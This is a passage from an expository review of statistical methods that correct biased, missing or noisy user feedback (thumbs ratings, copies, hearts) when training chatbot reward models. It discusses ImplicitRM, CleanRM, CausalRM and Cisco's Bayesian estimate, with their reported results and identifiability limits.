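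Even when requests are sent at random, the correction relies partly on the bell-curve assumption. The developer knows the shares of users who press thumbs up and thumbs down in each group, with and without a request. These four numbers depend on five unknowns, which are the share of users who are satisfied and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users in each group. Heckman's assumption describes the four response rates with three numbers, which leaves four unknowns and makes a solution possible. If nearly everyone who gets a request responds, the assumption matters little.

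### ImplicitRM

Copies, likes and shares are harder to correct than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because they record only approval. ImplicitRM, the method Wang and colleagues propose for such signals, sorts answers into four groups by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act.

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copy | No copy |
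| Disliked the answer | No copy | No copy |

The method uses two models together. One estimates p, the chance that the user liked the answer, and becomes the reward model. The other estimates t, the chance that the user was inclined to act. A copied answer certainly belongs in the top left group, where the user liked the answer and was inclined to act. The method spreads every other answer over the remaining three groups according to the current estimates. If p is 0.6 and t is 0.3, there is a 51% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer but wasn't inclined to act, a 34% chance that the user neither liked it nor was inclined to act, and a 15% chance that the user was inclined to act but disliked it.

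The reward model then trains on that answer as if its label were 51% "liked" and 49% "disliked". The other model trains in the same way on the chance that the user was inclined to act. The two new estimates change the group probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on HelpSteer's helpfulness scores, on UltraFeedback, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of answers rated for harmfulness. They turned the scores into "good" or "bad" labels and hid some of the "good" labels. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

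| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every unmarked answer as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting worsened the HelpSteer result and barely changed the UltraFeedback one. It requires data on which answers people disliked, and here it had to treat every unmarked answer as disliked. Most of the stronger competing methods come from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known positives and on unlabelled examples that may be positive or negative. These methods usually assume that every good answer is equally likely to be marked. ImplicitRM outperformed the best competing method by 0.03 to 0.05.

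The simulation was a weak test of ImplicitRM's main purpose, which is to correct for some kinds of answer prompting more reactions than others. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers hid good labels at random, so every good answer was equally likely to keep its label. The simulation had no equivalent of users who copy factual answers but not chat replies. When the team switched off the part that estimates t, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219. Wang and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the inclination to act varies between answers, but it didn't vary among the good answers in this simulation, so the drop must have another cause.

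Errors that may not matter for training also lower R². Suppose that half of all answers are good and half of the good ones lose their mark. A model trained on the remaining marks could predict 0.5 for the good answers and 0 for the bad ones. It would rank every good answer above every bad one, but its R² would be only 0.5. Part of ImplicitRM's gain may therefore come from raising its predictions to the right level, which wouldn't change which answer scores higher.

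The team's last experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers used the reward models to train language models with a method that compares several answers to the same prompt, so the overall level of the scores matters little. On HarmBench, a test of how safely a model handles harmful requests, one language model scored 0.926 after training with ImplicitRM, 0.838 with the reward model that counted unmarked answers as bad, and at most 0.906 with the rival methods the team tried. ImplicitRM therefore seems to have improved the ranking of answers too, at least for safety.

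Real response rates may also be much lower than the simulated ones. Wang and colleagues tested cases where between 10% and 90% of good answers kept their mark. At Meta's rate of hearts, if 80% of messages satisfy users, only about one good message in 800 gets a mark. Oversampling messages with hearts, as Han and colleagues did, would raise that share to about 12%, just inside the tested range.

### Why copies can't separate liking from acting

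Even perfect data would not solve ImplicitRM's harder problem, which is separating how many users like an answer from how many of those are inclined to copy it. Suppose that users copy 18% of a certain kind of answer. The log would look the same whether 60% of users liked it and 30% of those copied it, 30% liked it and 60% of those copied it, or 90% liked it and 20% of those copied it. We can learn only the product of the two shares, p × t, from the log.

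The algorithm can't choose between these pairs either. Starting from 0.6 and 0.3, it treats 18% of the answers as certainly liked and the other 82% as liked with a chance of 51%. The new estimate of p is

0.18 + 0.82 × 0.51 = 0.60,

so nothing changes. Starting from 0.9 and 0.2, it stays at 0.9 for the same reason. It stops at the first pair with the right product.

The formulas also treat the two factors alike, so swapping p and t throughout would fit the copies equally well. The data alone therefore don't determine which of the two models has learned what people like. That must depend on other features of the set-up, such as the starting values or what each model learns most easily.

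Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes what the developer most needs to find out. If the method overestimates how readily people copy code, it will underestimate how much they like code. Neither more data nor a check on new logs will reveal the mistake, because the wrong pair of estimates predicts future copies just as accurately as the right pair.

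It would help to know that some feature affects only whether people react to an answer, not how much they like it. If people copy less on a phone than on a laptop but like the same answers on both, the developer can remove the effect of the device by comparing answers on the same device. This doesn't solve the most worrying case, in which a cheerful tone or a closing question changes both how much people like an answer and how readily they react to it.

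### A small sample of trusted labels

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses wrong and missing labels together. Users sometimes give feedback that doesn't match their real preference, and they mostly rate answers they feel strongly about. The method adjusts the loss for the estimated rate of mistakes and then applies inverse propensity weights. *CausalRM* reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. Both are safety tests, so the gains don't directly show how well the method recovered the opinions of users who gave no rating. As in the coding example, a weight that depends only on the answer also can't correct for dissatisfied users rating the same kind of answer more often than satisfied users do.

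An overlapping team looked for the missing information outside the feedback. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, study labels that are wrong instead of missing. Let μ be the chance that a good answer gets the label "bad" and ν the chance that a bad answer gets the label "good". If a share q of answers is truly good, then

share labelled good = (1 − μ − ν) × q + ν.

Suppose 80% of answers are good, raters label 10% of the good answers "bad" (μ), and they label 20% of the bad answers "good" (ν). Then 76% of the labels will be "good". Someone who knows μ and ν can work backwards from 76% to 80%. Without them, the equation has three unknowns, and the labels provide only one number for each kind of answer. Pan and colleagues note that error rates that vary from one answer to the next generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone.

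They therefore set aside 5% of the training data with correct labels. A separate model estimates μ and ν for every answer, and training adjusts it until the corrected labels look like the correct labels of similar answers. On HelpSteer, the reward model's R² was −0.187 without any correction, 0.100 with a single error rate for all answers, and 0.343 with the full method. The best of 20 rival corrections reached 0.291. The researchers again simulated the errors and made them vary between answers, which favours a method built for such variation.

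The same equation covers missing ratings if every silent user is counted as dissatisfied. Every good answer whose user didn't respond is then labeled "bad", so ν is zero and 1 − μ is the response rate of satisfied users. A trusted sample could therefore also show how much of a low copy rate is due to dislike and how much to inaction.

The correction is hard to use in practice because it divides by 1 − μ − ν, which can be very small. When Pan and colleagues varied the error rates up to 20%, the divisor stayed at 0.6 or more. If users gave hearts to 0.1% of messages, it would be close to 0.001, which would magnify random errors about a thousandfold. The correction also needs trusted labels. An expert can say whether an answer is correct, but the developer needs the opinions of users who would otherwise have stayed silent. Requesting ratings at random comes closest to collecting those opinions.

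A trusted sample corrects an average much better than it corrects a ranking. Suppose that a random sample shows 80% satisfaction, while only half of the voluntary ratings are thumbs-up. Each thumbs-up should then count four times as much as a thumbs-down. In a reward model trained on rated answers, this adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds of every answer and leaves their order unchanged. To correct the order, the developer must know how response rates differ between kinds of answer. If each kind needs 1,000 trusted labels, 50 kinds need 50,000.

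### Cisco's correction method

Morandi and Viswanathan estimate a system's overall satisfaction rate, an easier target than a reward model. Their method groups prompts into topics by meaning, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and averages those estimates, weighting each by the topic's true size. This is post-stratification with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior, the range of values the analyst considers plausible beforehand.

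Each topic has two observed numbers, the share of answers with a rating and the share of those ratings that are positive, but the model has three unknowns per topic: satisfaction and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Morandi and Viswanathan supply the missing information through priors on the response rates. They assume that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with a wide margin around both values. They add no prior information about satisfaction.

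To test the method, the researchers took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and counted an answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. They left out about half of the answers because the sorting program couldn't place them in any topic. True satisfaction was 62.5%. A simulation then decided who responded, with a different response rate and a different ratio between dissatisfied and satisfied users for each topic. The table shows each method's error in percentage points as the largest possible ratio rose from 1 to 30.

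| Method | Ratio 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.2 | 11.8 | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Same response rates for all topics | 9.8 | 26.7 | 22.2 | 16.4 |
| Separate response rates, vague priors | 10.9 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 35.9 |
| Separate response rates, informed priors | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

With informed priors, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. With a ratio of up to 10, the Bayesian models without them were off by 22 to 33 points. Assuming the same response rates for all topics applies the approach of the eBay equations to chatbots, with topics in place of sellers' opinions. This assumption makes the problem solvable, but it was false in this simulation, and the method estimated satisfaction at 85%.

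Informed priors improve the estimate only if they are roughly right for the system in question, and a real developer's might not be. In the simulation, the prior for satisfied users' response rate was centred on exactly the true average, 7%. But when dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the prior on the ratio of the two rates was wrong. The informed method was then off by 12.5 points, while simple weighting was almost perfect.

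Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from a feedback dashboard. For this step, the developer assumes that half of all users are satisfied. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, the response rate is then 10% for satisfied users and twice that for dissatisfied users, a ratio of 2. But putting these two values into the odds identity returns a satisfaction rate of 50% whatever the dashboard shows. The researchers argue that the step isn't circular, because the margins around the values are wide enough to cover any plausible level of quality. The centre of the prior still pulls the estimate towards 50%, though, and the ratings within a topic can't correct this. The pull did little harm in the tests, where the true satisfaction rate was always 62.5%, but it could do much more harm for a system that satisfies 90% of its users.

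In 50 repeated simulations, the method's 95% interval always contained the true value. But the typical interval was 40 points wide, too wide for a developer to tell whether a new model satisfied 5% more users than the old one.

Ordinary checks of a model's fit don't show which correction is right. Morandi and Viswanathan compared how well each model predicted feedback on a topic it hadn't seen. The informed model scored −133.6 and the basic topic model scored almost the same, −134.7, even though its estimate of satisfaction was off by 26 points. They therefore recommend checking the estimate against a small set of human-labelled answers.

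### Tests on real ratings

In the experiments on ImplicitRM, CleanRM and Cisco's method, the researchers hid or altered labels they already had. They could therefore compare their results with the original labels, but they also chose which ratings were missing.

Recommender systems, which suggest songs or products, have had a more realistic test. The Yahoo music listeners whom Marlin and colleagues surveyed had rated songs of their own choice and then ten songs picked at random. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) trained a model on the voluntary ratings, using inverse propensity weights. It predicted the ratings of the random songs better than the same model without weights.

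Unlike ordinary weights, theirs depended on the score itself. The team compared the voluntary ratings with a small part of the ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate how likely listeners were to rate a song they would give one star, two stars and so on. This corrects for ratings that are missing not at random, but it requires some ratings of random songs, because the voluntary ratings alone can't supply the weights.

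The BlenderBot data allow a rough check for chatbots. Users gave a thumbs-up in 48% of their ratings, while crowdworkers' judgments suggest that about 82% of all messages were good. Cisco's central assumption, that dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to respond, would raise the 48% to 70%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. The full range of 1.5 to 6 times gives 58% to 85%, which includes the crowdworkers' figure but is too wide to be very useful. Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in judgment rather than in who responded, since users and crowdworkers often disagreed about the same message.
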